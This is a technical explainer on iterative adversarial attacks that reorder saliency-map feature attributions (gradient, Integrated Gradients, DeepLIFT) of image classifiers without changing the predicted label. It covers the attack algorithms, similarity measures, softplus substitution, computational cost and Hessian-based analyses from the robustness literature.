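# Iterative attacks on feature-importance explanations: the top-k attack, the attribution method and the dissimilarity measure

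## Feature attributions and the goal of an attack on them

An attribution method scores each input feature by its importance to one prediction of a machine-learning model. For an image classifier, the features are usually pixels, and the scores displayed as an image form a saliency map. People use these maps to check which part of an image a model relied on. An iterative feature-importance attack is a search, in many small steps, for a slight change to the input that rearranges the scores without changing the predicted label. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) introduced these attacks in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*. In their survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, Baniecki and Biecek (2023) credit them with the first adversarial attack on an explanation method. How well an attack works depends on the attribution method, how many top-ranked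 features the attacker targets, and how one measures the change in the scores.

### The classifier and its gradient

A classifier takes an input x, a list of d numbers, and computes one score for each class. The label is the class with the highest score. A final operation, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one, but attributions usually start from the score before the softmax. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) describes this as the convention, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, also uses the pre-softmax score. Below, S(x) is the pre-softmax score for the predicted class.

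The gradient of S is the list of its partial derivatives, one per feature. Each derivative is the rate at which the score changes when only that feature changes.

Many image networks use the ReLU activation, which returns its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. Its slope switches abruptly between 0 and 1. A network built from linear layers and ReLUs is therefore piecewise linear, and its gradient is constant within each piece but can jump at the border between pieces. A small step across a border can change the ranking of the features. Within a piece the second derivative is zero, so the attacker can't use it to choose a direction for the search. Attackers therefore replace ReLU with softplus, a smooth approximation, while they search.

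### Three attribution methods

The simple gradient method scores feature j by the size of its derivative, |∂S/∂x_j|. It is cheap and it has a known defect, saturation. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate the defect with a network of one variable and one ReLU:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the simple gradient method gives x no importance, even though only x could have raised the output.

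Their remedy is Integrated Gradients (IG). The user picks a baseline b, an input meant to carry no signal, such as an all-black image. IG averages the gradient along the straight line from b to x and multiplies the average by the difference between the two:

$$\mathrm{IG}_j(x) = (x_j - b_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S(b + \alpha(x - b))}{\partial x_j}\, d\alpha$$

In practice a program replaces the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced points:

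$$\mathrm{IG}_j(x) \approx (x_j - b_j)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial S\left(b + \frac{k}{m}(x - b)\right)}{\partial x_j}$$

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were enough to approximate the integral to within 5 percent. For a highly nonlinear translation network, however, they used 100 to 1,000 steps. Ghorbani and colleagues used 100 steps in their attacks.

IG scores satisfy completeness, meaning that they add up to S(x) − S(b), the change in output between baseline and input. The user can therefore check the computed scores and use more steps if their sum doesn't match this change. In the one-ReLU example with baseline 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so its average is 1/2. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives x a score of 1, which equals the change in output.

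A feature whose value equals its baseline value gets a score of zero however the network uses it, because the factor (x_j − b_j) is zero. With a black baseline, for example, black pixels always score zero. Ghorbani and colleagues used average images as baselines instead.

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) proposed DeepLIFT, which also starts from a reference input. DeepLIFT runs the network on both the reference and the actual input and records how much each neuron's activation differs between the two. It then works backward layer by layer from the output to the input features, dividing the output's difference among the neurons that feed it. The contributions at each stage add up to the difference being divided, much as in completeness. Ghorbani and colleagues attacked the version that uses the "Rescale" rule.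 At a ReLU, this rule uses the ratio of the change in output to the change in input, where the gradient method would use the slope.

In the one-ReLU example, the ReLU's input falls from 1 to −1 and its output falls from 1 to 0, so the ratio of output change to input change is 1/2. The two minus signs elsewhere in the formula cancel, so x gets an attribution of 1/2 × 2 = 1, the same as with IG. This agreement is expected in so small a network. Sarpong and Commey cite as a known result that DeepLIFT with this rule converges to IG in the limit of small input increments. In deeper networks the two methods can give different attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two networks that compute the same function but receive different DeepLIFT scores, which cannot happen with IG.

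### Why the scores sum to one

The three methods produce raw scores on different scales. Ghorbani and colleagues take the absolute value of each raw score A_j and divide by the total, which gives the normalised map

$$I(x)_j = \frac{|A_j(x)|}{\sum_{i=1}^{d} |A_i(x)|}$$

They normalise the maps because an attack should have to change the relative importance of features. Suppose three features have raw scores 6, 3 and 1, and a perturbation halves them to 3, 1.5 and 0.5. The Euclidean distance between the unnormalised maps is large, but the ranking is the same and a person looking at the picture would see no difference. After normalisation both maps are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), so the attack has achieved nothing. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, also scale their maps to sum to one before comparing them.

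Taking the absolute value hides whether a feature counted for or against the class, and IG scores processed this way no longer add up to the change in output.

### The attacker's problem

Ghorbani and colleagues state the attack as a constrained optimisation. The attacker looks for a change δ to the input that solves

$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(I(x),\, I(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon, \quad \mathrm{label}(x+\delta) = \mathrm{label}(x)$$

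Here D is the dissimilarity function, which grows as the two maps become more different. It has to be differentiable because the attack increases it in small steps that follow its gradient. A count of how many of the top 1,000 pixels dropped out changes only in whole-number jumps, so it has no useful gradient. The top-k attack instead lowers the total score of the original top-k pixels.

The perturbation budget ε limits the largest change to any single feature. For example, *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* (Kamath, Mittal and colleagues, 2023) uses a budget of 8/255 on two of its datasets, so each colour value may change by at most 8 of its 255 steps, which is hard to see. Because the limit applies to each value separately, the attacker can change all 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 pixel colour image at once, in coordinated directions. The size of the perturbation can also be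 measured with other norms, and *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues, 2020) writes the same problem for a general norm.

The label constraint separates this attack from the ordinary adversarial example, in which an attacker makes a small change to an input so that the classifier gets it wrong. Baniecki and Biecek compare the two, where f is the model, g is the explanation and x′ is the altered input. The attacker seeks f(x) ≠ f(x′) in the ordinary attack, and g(f, x) ≠ g(f, x′) with f(x) ≈ f(x′) in the attack on explanations. A reference page by DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, also lists the reverse case, in which the prediction changes and the explanation stays similar.

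An unchanged label is a weak condition, however. The model's confidence could fall from 99 percent to 51 percent without violating it. Dombrowski and colleagues set the attacker a harder task: the whole vector of outputs must stay nearly constant, and the new map must resemble a target map h^t that the attacker chose beforehand. With g now standing for the network's output and h for its map, they minimise

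$$\|h(x+\delta) - h^t\|^2 + \gamma\,\|g(x+\delta) - g(x)\|^2$$

where γ sets how much weight the output gets relative to the map.

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, make the same point as an objection to the usual tests. Attribution methods compute their scores from the model's output, so if the output changes, a changed map may accurately reflect that. They propose calling two inputs similar only if their class scores are also within a fixed tolerance of each other. Closeness in pixels does not guarantee this. In one of their examples, adding uniform random noise of up to 0.05 per feature caused the network to misclassify about half of the noisy copies of an image, and raising the noise to 0.06 increased this to 85 percent.

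Even when the output is held fixed, a successful attack does not prove that the attribution method malfunctioned. Ghorbani and colleagues state that the simple gradient correctly measures local sensitivity at both the original and the altered input. The maps differ because the network behaves differently at the two points. The attack therefore tests a model and an attribution method together, and blaming either one requires further evidence. This distinction is of limited help to someone relying on the maps, since they disagree either way.

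### Access to the model, and who could be harmed

In its basic form, the attack assumes white-box access: the attacker knows the network's architecture and weights. Each step requires the derivative of D with respect to every input feature, computed through the attribution method and then the network. So the attacker also needs to know which attribution method the user will run and, for IG or DeepLIFT, which baseline. These are demanding assumptions. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a study of radiology models, identifies direct access to the architecture as especially risky. The attacker can change the input before it reaches the model and the attribution software, but cannot change either of them.

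The attacks covered here alter only the input to a fixed model. Explanations can also be manipulated by altering the model's weights, as Anders and colleagues do while leaving the input unchanged, or by poisoning its training data.

The standard example of the harm is hypothetical. A classifier correctly labels a pathology image as malignant, and a clinician uses the saliency map to decide where to investigate or take a biopsy. Someone has altered the image imperceptibly so that the map highlights healthy tissue while the label stays correct. The clinician samples the wrong place, and the patient is harmed. Ghorbani and colleagues describe this danger and add that such an attack may be especially hard to detect because the label has not changed. They also mention lending, where a borrower and a lender may both want to know why a model considers someone a credit risk.

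Clinicians might well look at such maps. Sundararajan and colleagues applied IG to a network that grades diabetic eye disease and suggested that retina specialists could use the result to decide borderline cases. Work on medical imaging still treats the fragility of the maps as a concern, as *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) does in a case study of breast MRI. But Ghorbani and colleagues ran their experiments on benchmark photographs, with no clinician making decisions from the altered maps. An attacker with this much access could also change the diagnosis itself, and the best available reason for changing only the map is that this is harder to notice. The concern may not depend on a deliberate attacker, since Ghorbani and colleagues count measurement bias among the possible sources of small systematic changes.

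### Measuring how far a map has moved

After the attack, researchers compare the original map with the new one using an evaluation measure, which may differ from the quantity the attack increased. The table defines common measures and applies each to a toy example with five features in a row, whose scores before the attack are 0.40, 0.25, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. The attack swaps only the scores of the first and third features.

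| Measure | How to compute it | Identical maps | Toy case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k intersection | Number of features in the top-k set both before and after, divided by k | 1 | 0.5 for k = 2 |
| Spearman rank correlation | Correlation between the two lists of ranks | 1 | 0.6 |
| Kendall rank correlation | Share of feature pairs in the same order, minus the share in reversed order | 1 | 0.4 |
| Cosine similarity | Dot product of the maps, divided by the product of their lengths | 1 | 0.85 |
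| Euclidean distance | Square root of the summed squared differences in score | 0 | 0.28 |
| Displacement of the center of mass | Distance between the score-weighted average positions | 0 | 0.4 positions |

The choice of k alone can determine whether the same swap counts as mild or severe. In the toy case, the top-k intersection is 0 for k = 1 but reaches its maximum of 1 for k = 3, because the same three features are at the top of both lists.

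Kamath and colleagues point out that top-k intersection and the two rank correlations depend only on the order of the features, so a tiny change in score can count as much as a large one if it swaps two ranks. They argue that this overstates the damage from small local shifts. Cosine similarity and Euclidean distance use the scores themselves. Wang and colleagues report cosine distance (one minus the similarity) because its range does not depend on the number of features, which makes results comparable across datasets. Of the six measures, only the displacement of the center of mass depends on where in the image the importance moved. However, this displacement is zero if importance spreads evenly outward from the same center.

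The measures can also give very different results on real images. *Robust Attribution Regularization* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2019) shows a flower photograph for which an attack on IG left only 0.1 percent of the top 1,000 pixels in place. The Kendall correlation over the whole map was still 0.26, so the full ranking kept some of its order. The chance level of top-k intersection is above zero. Two unrelated rankings of the 50,176 pixels in a 224-by-224 image would share about 2 percent of their top 1,000 on average, and this expected percentage grows in proportion to k.

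## How the iterative attack works, step by step

No formula gives the best perturbation for a deep network, so the attacker searches for a good one by changing the input a little at a time. *Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research* (Chang and Lipson, 2019) describes the attack on attribution maps as a modification of the fast gradient sign method, an early way to fool classifiers. That method takes a single step, moving every pixel up or down by the same amount to increase the classifier's error. The modified attack increases the dissimilarity between two attribution maps instead, and repeats the step hundreds of times.

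### The algorithm

The attacker needs the input x, the budget ε, a program that computes the normalised map I, a number of steps P and a step size η. Ghorbani and colleagues used P = 300 and η = 0.5 for all their iterative attacks. The procedure is:

1. Choose a dissimilarity function D and set the starting point $x^{(0)}$ to x.
2. Compute the gradient of D at the current input and move every feature by η in the direction that increases D: $x^{(p)} = x^{(p-1)} + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla D(x^{(p-1)}))$.
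3. If a feature is now more than ε away from its original value, move it back to the limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until P steps are complete.
5. Among the P inputs visited, discard those with a different predicted label and return the one with the largest D.

The three versions of the attack differ only in step 1. For the top-k attack, the attacker finds the top-k set B of the original map and uses

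$$D(x') = -\sum_{i \in B} I(x')_i$$

The set B stays fixed during the search, so D changes smoothly even when features change places in the ranking. Since the scores sum to one, any importance that leaves B goes to other features, but the attacker doesn't control which ones. D can also rise without changing the top-k set. For example, if k = 2 and the scores go from (0.40, 0.25, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05) to (0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10), D rises from −0.65 to −0.55, but the same two features are on top and the top-k intersection is still 1.

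For the targeted attack, the attacker picks a region A of the image and increases the importance inside it:

$$D(x') = \sum_{i \in A} I(x')_i$$

Ghorbani and colleagues demonstrated this on a photograph of a trailer truck. They used a segmentation program to outline a cloud above the truck, and with ε = 8 they moved the focus of the map onto the cloud under all three attribution methods. The label remained "trailer truck". They give no average results for this version because each image needs its own target region. *Resilience of Bayesian Layer-Wise Explanations under Adversarial Attacks* (2021) reuses the top-k and target-region objectives but defines k as a percentage of the pixels instead of a count.

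The mass-center attack applies only to data with a spatial layout. The center of mass C is the average pixel position, weighted by importance, and the attacker moves it as far as possible from where it was:

$$D(x') = \|C(x') - C(x)\|_2, \qquad C(x') = \sum_{i,j} I(x')_{i,j}\,(i,j)$$

Ghorbani and colleagues chose this objective because the center of mass often captures where a user looks. However, the distance is zero at the starting point, where its gradient is undefined, so a program has to nudge the input in some direction before the first proper step. The other two objectives don't have this problem.

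### Why the steps have this form

Step 2 uses only the sign of the gradient, so a feature with a tiny derivative moves as far as one with a huge derivative. If g is the gradient of D and the budget lets each feature j change by an amount $\delta_j$ of at most η in either direction, then D increases by approximately $\sum_j g_j \delta_j$, to first order. This sum is largest when every feature moves the full distance η in the direction given by the sign of $g_j$. The approximation is accurate only near the current input, so the attacker takes small steps and recomputes the gradient each time.

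At the original settings of ε = 8 and η = 0.5, a pixel that always moves in the same direction reaches its limit after 16 of the 300 steps. Most of the search therefore takes place with many pixels already at their limits, while others switch direction as the gradient changes. Without clipping, a pixel could drift by 150 levels out of 255, which would be plainly visible. The printed algorithm limits only the distance from the original image. Dombrowski and colleagues also clamp the pixels to the valid range after every iteration.

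Steps 2 and 3 don't constrain the label, so the search can move into another class and come back. The attacker accounts for this only at the end, when choosing which input to keep. Choosing the best input instead of the last one also guards against overshooting, since steps of a fixed size don't converge. Ghorbani and colleagues report that the label stayed the same for all their images and that the model's confidence did not change significantly. The confidence result is more informative, because the algorithm selects for an unchanged label but not for unchanged confidence.

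Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, propose a variant of IG and test its stability with an attack that takes the label into account during the search. Their dissimilarity function is the cosine distance between the maps, minus a penalty whenever another class overtakes the original one. They take 100 signed steps from each of three random starting points, gradually reducing the step size to a tenth of its initial value. If the final input still has the wrong label, they shrink the perturbation until the original label returns. Several starting points help because the search can get stuck at a mediocre solution, and a single run would then make the attribution method look more stable than it is.

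### An example with two features

Take the score

$$S(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1^2 + x_2^2)$$

at the input x = (1.00, 0.95), with k = 1, ε = 0.05 and a step size of 0.05. Suppose that the label depends only on whether S exceeds some threshold. The score is (1 + 0.9025)/2 = 0.95125.

The gradient of S is (x₁, x₂), so the simple gradient method gives raw scores of 1.00 and 0.95. After division by their sum, 1.95, the map is (0.513, 0.487). Feature 1 is on top and forms the set B. The dissimilarity function for the top-k attack and its derivatives are

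$$D = -\frac{x_1}{x_1 + x_2}, \qquad \frac{\partial D}{\partial x_1} = -\frac{x_2}{(x_1+x_2)^2} \approx -0.25, \qquad \frac{\partial D}{\partial x_2} = \frac{x_1}{(x_1+x_2)^2} \approx 0.26$$

The signs are minus for x₁ and plus for x₂, so one step lowers x₁ by 0.05 and raises x₂ by 0.05, which gives (0.95, 1.00). Both changes are within the budget. The score is (0.9025 + 1)/2 = 0.95125, the same as before, so the label can't have changed. But the map is now (0.487, 0.513), so feature 2 ranks first. A second step would take the input to (0.90, 1.05), and clipping would return it to (0.95, 1.00).

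IG with a baseline of zero gives the same outcome. Along the path from (0, 0) to x, the derivative with respect to feature j grows steadily from 0 to x_j, so its average is x_j/2. Multiplying by x_j gives a score of x_j²/2. The scores before the attack are 0.5 and 0.45125, which add up to S as completeness requires. After the attack they are 0.45125 and 0.5. The derivatives of D have the same signs under IG, so an attacker who targets IG would take the same step.

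The top-1 intersection fell from 1 to 0, the lowest possible value, even though each simple-gradient score changed by only about 0.026 and the cosine similarity between the two maps is 0.999. The two features were nearly tied at the start, so any budget over 0.025 would have been enough to swap them. The example shows that the top feature can change while the output stays fixed, but a drastic change to the whole map takes a network with a more complicated gradient.

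### Why the search stalls in a ReLU network

The attack on the simple gradient worked in the example because the slope of S depends on x. In general, the attacker has to know how each importance score responds to each feature. For the simple gradient, before normalisation, this response is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x_j}\left|\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}\right| = \mathrm{sign}\!\left(\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}\right) \frac{\partial^2 S}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}$$

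The second derivatives on the right are the entries of the input Hessian, which are all zero inside each linear piece of a ReLU network. The gradient of D is then also zero, and since the sign of zero is zero, step 2 leaves the input unchanged, even if it is close to the border of the piece.

Replacing ReLU with softplus gets the search moving again:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log(1 + e^{\beta z})$$

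The parameter β sets how sharply the function bends. The function differs most from ReLU at z = 0, where the gap is log(2)/β, or about 0.07 for β = 10 and 0.007 for β = 100. A large β therefore keeps the substitute network close to the real one, but it also concentrates the second derivative in a narrow band around zero. At a distance of 0.1 from zero, the second derivative is about 2 for β = 10 and about 0.005 for β = 100. The attacker has to balance how accurately the substitute matches the real network against how much usable signal the second derivative provides.

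Dombrowski and colleagues handle this by raising β from 10 to 100 during the search, so that early steps get a broad signal and late steps use a more faithful network. They found that this gave slightly better results but was not essential. For one network, DenseNet-121, they had to raise β from 30 to 300 instead, because at lower values the softplus map did not resemble the ReLU map.

Other researchers ran into the same obstacle. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) makes the same swap, but uses second derivatives to measure how features interact rather than to carry out an attack. *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (2018) describes an attack on gradient maps that replaces the slope of ReLU with a smooth function when computing gradients. The paper states that the Hessian is zero in ReLU networks, which is true for the pre-softmax score but not strictly true for the class probability that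 the paper uses, because the softmax is itself curved.

The attack uses the softplus network only to find a direction. The user runs the original ReLU network, and a perturbation could in principle change the softplus network's map while barely affecting the original's. A proper test therefore feeds the finished input to the original network and compares maps there. Ghorbani and colleagues found that their perturbed images were effective against the original network, and Dombrowski and colleagues ran the same check. Myana and colleagues use softplus only during the search and compute every reported number on the original network. They also point out that many modern networks use smooth activations from the start and need no swap.

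### The term that survives in Integrated Gradients

Ghorbani and colleagues state in a footnote that the gradient of D is zero in ReLU networks. This is true of the simple gradient but not quite true of IG. Write the IG score as $(x_i - b_i)\,\bar g_i$, where $\bar g_i$ is the average gradient along the path. By the product rule,

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{IG}_i}{\partial x_j} = \begin{cases} \bar g_i + (x_i - b_i)\,\dfrac{\partial \bar g_i}{\partial x_i} & \text{if } i = j \\[2ex] (x_i - b_i)\,\dfrac{\partial \bar g_i}{\partial x_j} & \text{if } i \neq j \end{cases}$$

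When a program computes the average gradient of a ReLU network from a finite number of path points, the derivatives of that average are zero except at borders between the network's linear pieces. The first term, $\bar g_i$, remains because it comes from the multiplication by the input and does not depend on curvature.

For example, take the linear score S = x₁ + 0.95x₂ at the input (1, 1). The gradient is (1, 0.95) everywhere, so changing the input doesn't alter the simple gradient map. The IG scores with a zero baseline are x₁ and 0.95x₂. Moving the input to (0.95, 1.05) changes them from (1, 0.95) to (0.95, 0.9975), so x₂ replaces x₁ as the top feature.

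On real images, the attacker can change the scores only slightly through this surviving term. If a pixel differs from its baseline by 100 levels, shifting it by 8 levels changes its raw score by 8 percent as long as the average gradient stays the same. Larger changes require a change in the average gradient, which happens as points on the path cross into other linear pieces. The swap to softplus is still worthwhile for IG because it gives the attacker information about those crossings.

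DeepLIFT is not entirely flat either, because the ratio in its Rescale rule varies smoothly with the input when the reference and the actual input lie on opposite sides of a ReLU's bend.

### Attributing log-probabilities instead

A newer alternative avoids the swap by changing the quantity under explanation. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, compute attributions for the negative log-probability of the predicted class c. If S_k is the pre-softmax score of class k and p_k its probability, then

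$$-\log p_c = \log\sum_k e^{S_k} - S_c, \qquad \nabla(-\log p_c) = \sum_k p_k \nabla S_k - \nabla S_c$$

The gradient is a mixture of the gradients of all the class scores. Inside a linear piece, each $\nabla S_k$ is constant, but the probabilities that weight them change with the input. Differentiating once more gives

$$\nabla^2(-\log p_c) = J^\top\!\left(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\right)J + \sum_k p_k \nabla^2 S_k - \nabla^2 S_c$$

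where the rows of J are the gradients of the class scores. In a ReLU network the last two terms vanish and the first one generally does not. The attacker can therefore search on the real network, with no substitute.

Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that this simplifies the procedure and is closer to how people use networks in practice. They also found that permanently replacing the activations of a trained ResNet-50 to stabilise its maps reduced its accuracy on a ten-class dataset from 77 percent to 10 percent, the level of random guessing. An attacker who swaps the activations only during the search, with a large β, runs much less risk of this.

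For the simple gradient, this alternative fails when there are only two classes. With a single rival class r, the gradient of the negative log-probability is $(1 - p_c)(\nabla S_r - \nabla S_c)$. Within a linear piece only the factor $(1 - p_c)$ can change, and normalisation removes it, so the attacker still has no gradient to follow. With three or more classes, the balance among the rivals can shift within a piece, which changes the map. But the surviving term contains no information about the jumps at the borders between pieces, so the search may miss larger changes that it could have found with a softplus network.

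The gradient of the log-probability depends on what distinguishes the predicted class from the other classes, while the gradient of the pre-softmax score, the usual choice, depends on the predicted class alone. A result for one kind of map may therefore not hold for the other. Mehrpanah and colleagues attack gradient-based maps with only 10 steps of size 0.01. They say that the absolute values may depend on such settings, so their numbers are better for comparing models with each other than for judging the worst an attacker could do.

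### Steering the map toward a chosen picture

In the attacks above, the attacker controls at most which region gains importance. Dombrowski and colleagues let the attacker specify the whole map, using the loss given earlier, a squared distance to a target map plus an output penalty. The target can be anything with the same dimensions as a map. In their opening example, it is an image of text saying that the explanation was manipulated.

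Unlike the original algorithm, the search uses ordinary gradient descent, so features with larger derivatives change more. It also applies the output penalty at every step, whereas the original attack only checks the label at the end. Another difference is that the loss as printed sets no fixed limit on the change to each pixel. The researchers instead measured afterwards how close the perturbed images were to the original images.

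The map term needs a large weight, 10¹¹ in the paper's main experiments. The maps sum to one, so in an image of 50,176 pixels a typical score is about 0.00002, and its square is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. Without the large weight, the map term would barely affect the optimisation.

They tested the attack on VGG-16, a standard image network, with 100 randomly selected ImageNet images for each of six explanation methods. Three of the methods were the gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, and IG. The others were:

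- guided backpropagation, which sets negative values to zero as the gradient passes backward through the activations;
- layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the output score among the neurons of each layer in turn, down to the pixels;
- pattern attribution, which works like backpropagation but multiplies the weights by patterns learned from data.

Each run used two random images. One supplied the target map, and the researchers perturbed the other until its map resembled the target. In one pair, a photograph of a dog got an explanation map like that of a cat. By three similarity measures, the new maps closely matched their targets and the perturbed images closely matched the originals.

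The classification stayed the same in every case. The median change in the output, measured as the length of the difference between the two output vectors, was of order 0.001 for all six methods. No single entry can change by more than this length, so in a typical run no class gained or lost more than a few tenths of a percentage point of probability. This largely answers the objection that a map may change only because the output did. The team found comparable results on three other networks (ResNet-18, AlexNet and DenseNet-121) and also succeeded on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images. They explained the effect through the curvature of the surfaces on which the output is constant.

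### What the attack costs

To attack the simple gradient, a program first runs the network forward and backward to get the map. It then backpropagates through that whole computation to find how D depends on each pixel. This second backward pass computes the product of the input Hessian and one particular vector, so the program never has to build the full Hessian, which would have more than 22 billion entries for a 224 by 224 colour image. Each step therefore takes only a few times as much computation as an ordinary gradient.

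IG multiplies this computation by the number of points on its path, because the program has to differentiate through the gradient at each point. The table shows the resulting work per image in three studies. It gives an upper limit for Myana and colleagues, based on the 200 path points they use for their reported maps.

| Attack on IG | Search steps | Path points per map | Gradients to differentiate |
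|---|---|---|---|
| Ghorbani and colleagues | 300 | 100 | 30,000 |
| Dombrowski and colleagues | 500 | 30 | 15,000 |
| Myana and colleagues | 3 × 100 | up to 200 | up to 60,000 |

Myana and colleagues timed plain IG at about 1.6 milliseconds per path point for ResNet101 on an A100 graphics processor. At that rate, 300 maps with 100 path points each would take about 48 seconds per image, or nearly seven hours for the 512 ImageNet images in the original experiments. These estimates exclude the second backward pass. But the original experiments used SqueezeNet, a much smaller network, so each path point probably took less time.

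The amount of computation an attack requires can affect comparisons between methods. Dombrowski and colleagues ran 500 iterations against IG and 1,500 against each of the other five methods, though with a larger step size for IG. If researchers shorten the search because a method takes more computation to attack, that method may appear more robust than it is.

Myana and colleagues did not attack Blur IG, whose path consists of blurred copies of the image, because it required too much computation, roughly six times as much as IG per path point. They also left out Guided IG, which builds its path by choosing pixels one batch at a time. Those choices change abruptly, so the attacker has no reliable gradient of the map to follow. A gradient-free search might still succeed against Guided IG.

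## Mathematical analyses of why small input changes reorder features

An attacker's search can find a nearby input with a very different feature-importance map. To explain why such inputs exist so close to the original, mathematical analyses start from how fast the gradient changes as the input changes.

### The Hessian argument

The derivative ∂S/∂x_i is itself a function of all d features, so it has a first-order Taylor expansion around x:

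$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}(x+\delta) \approx \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}(x) + \sum_j \frac{\partial^2 S}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\,\delta_j$$

Writing this for every feature at once gives

$$\nabla S(x+\delta) - \nabla S(x) \approx H\delta$$

where H is the input Hessian. Over the same step the score changes by about ∇S·δ. The attacker therefore wants a δ for which Hδ is large and ∇S·δ is close to zero. For a linear model, H is zero and no perturbation can alter the simple gradient map.

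Ghorbani and colleagues use this formula to argue that the large number of input features makes maps fragile. Their model is a single unit, which takes a weighted sum of the features and passes it through a curved function φ:

$$S(x) = \varphi(w \cdot x), \qquad \nabla S = \varphi'(w \cdot x)\,w, \qquad H = \varphi''(w \cdot x)\,ww^\top$$

Dividing the change in feature i's score by the score itself gives the relative change

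$$\frac{(H\delta)_i}{(\nabla S)_i} = (w \cdot \delta)\,\frac{\varphi''(w \cdot x)}{\varphi'(w \cdot x)}$$

If no feature may change by more than ε, then w·δ is largest when δ = ε sign(w), and its value is ε times the 1-norm of w (the sum of the absolute weights). If w has unit length and d equal weights, each weight is 1/√d and the 1-norm is √d. The small changes add up across features, so with ε = 0.01 the perturbation shifts the unit's input by about 0.55 for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image and by about 3.9 for the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image.

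The growth depends on how the unit spreads its weights. A unit with only ten nonzero weights, all equal, shifts by at most 0.03 however large the image is. The argument also requires φ′ and φ″ to stay about the same as d grows. Ghorbani and colleagues justify this by saying that inputs and weights usually have a fixed length. But an image of unit length with 150,528 values has a typical value of 0.0026, so a change of 0.01 would be nearly four times the size of the feature. Real pixels have a fixed range instead, and the argument then requires w·x to stay moderate as images get larger, which is plausible if most of the image is unrelated to what the unit detects.

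Ghorbani and colleagues found CIFAR-10 maps harder to attack than ImageNet maps and took this as support for the idea that maps are easier to attack when the input has more features. But the two experiments also used different networks, and k was 100 out of 1,024 pixels for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 out of about 50,000 for ImageNet.

### Why one unit is not enough

The formula for the relative change has a more serious problem: its right-hand side does not depend on i. Every feature's score changes by the same factor, which normalisation removes:

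$$\frac{|\varphi'(w \cdot x)\,w_i|}{\sum_j |\varphi'(w \cdot x)\,w_j|} = \frac{|w_i|}{\|w\|_1}$$

The model's normalised simple gradient map is the same at every input where φ′ isn't zero. Ghorbani and colleagues call this the simplest model susceptible to the attack, but they normalise their maps so that a uniform rescaling doesn't count as a change. By that standard, no attack can change this model's simple gradient map. Under IG, the curved function again contributes one common factor, so the order of the features can change only through the multiplication by the input.

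A second unit fills the gap. Take 3,072 features and the score

$$S(x) = \varphi(w_1 \cdot x) + \varphi(w_2 \cdot x)$$

where φ is softplus with β = 10. Let w₁ have equal weights on the first half of the features and w₂ equal weights on the second half, both with unit length. Suppose that the inputs to the two units are 0.1 and −0.1. The slope of softplus is 1/(1 + e^(−βz)), which gives 0.73 for one unit and 0.27 for the other. The first half of the features therefore has 73 percent of the importance, and each of its 1,536 features outranks every feature in the second half.

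The attacker now lowers every feature in the first half by 0.0051 and raises every feature in the second half by the same amount, which is about 1.3 colour levels out of 255. These changes add up to 0.2 for each unit, so the units' inputs become −0.1 and 0.1. The score is unchanged because the two terms have swapped values. But the second half now has 73 percent of the importance, and the top-1,536 intersection has dropped from 1 to 0.

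The argument about dimension does hold in this example: the more features each unit has, the less each feature has to change. If each unit had only one feature, the attacker would have to move both features by more than 0.1 to reverse their order. With 1,536 features per unit, a change of just over 0.0026 is enough, and with 75,264 per unit, just under 0.0004. However, reordering features takes at least two units whose slopes can change by different factors.

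### Changing the map without changing the prediction

In the one-unit model, the perturbation that changes the gradient most is also the one that changes the score most, so an attack would endanger the label. Ghorbani and colleagues show that this is not generally true of a network with a hidden layer,

$$S(x) = \sum_j v_j\,\varphi(w_j \cdot x), \qquad H = \sum_j v_j\,\varphi''(w_j \cdot x)\,w_j w_j^\top$$

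If the weight vectors w_j are at right angles to each other, the unit-length perturbation that changes the gradient most points along a single weight vector, the one with the largest value of |v_j φ″(w_j·x)| ‖w_j‖². The direction that changes the score most is the gradient, which is a weighted sum of all the weight vectors. The two directions coincide only if one unit supplies the entire gradient. If 100 units contribute equally, the two directions are about 84 degrees apart.

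They measured this angle for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images on a network that they had retrained with softplus, and they present the histogram as evidence that the two directions are orthogonal, or about 90 degrees apart. However, two random directions in 3,072 input dimensions usually lie within 2 degrees of a right angle. An angle near 90 degrees therefore means that the directions have little in common, but it doesn't measure how far an attacker can change the map. The attacker also doesn't need the steepest direction, because keeping all ten class scores constant, to first order, rules out at most ten of the 3,072 dimensions.

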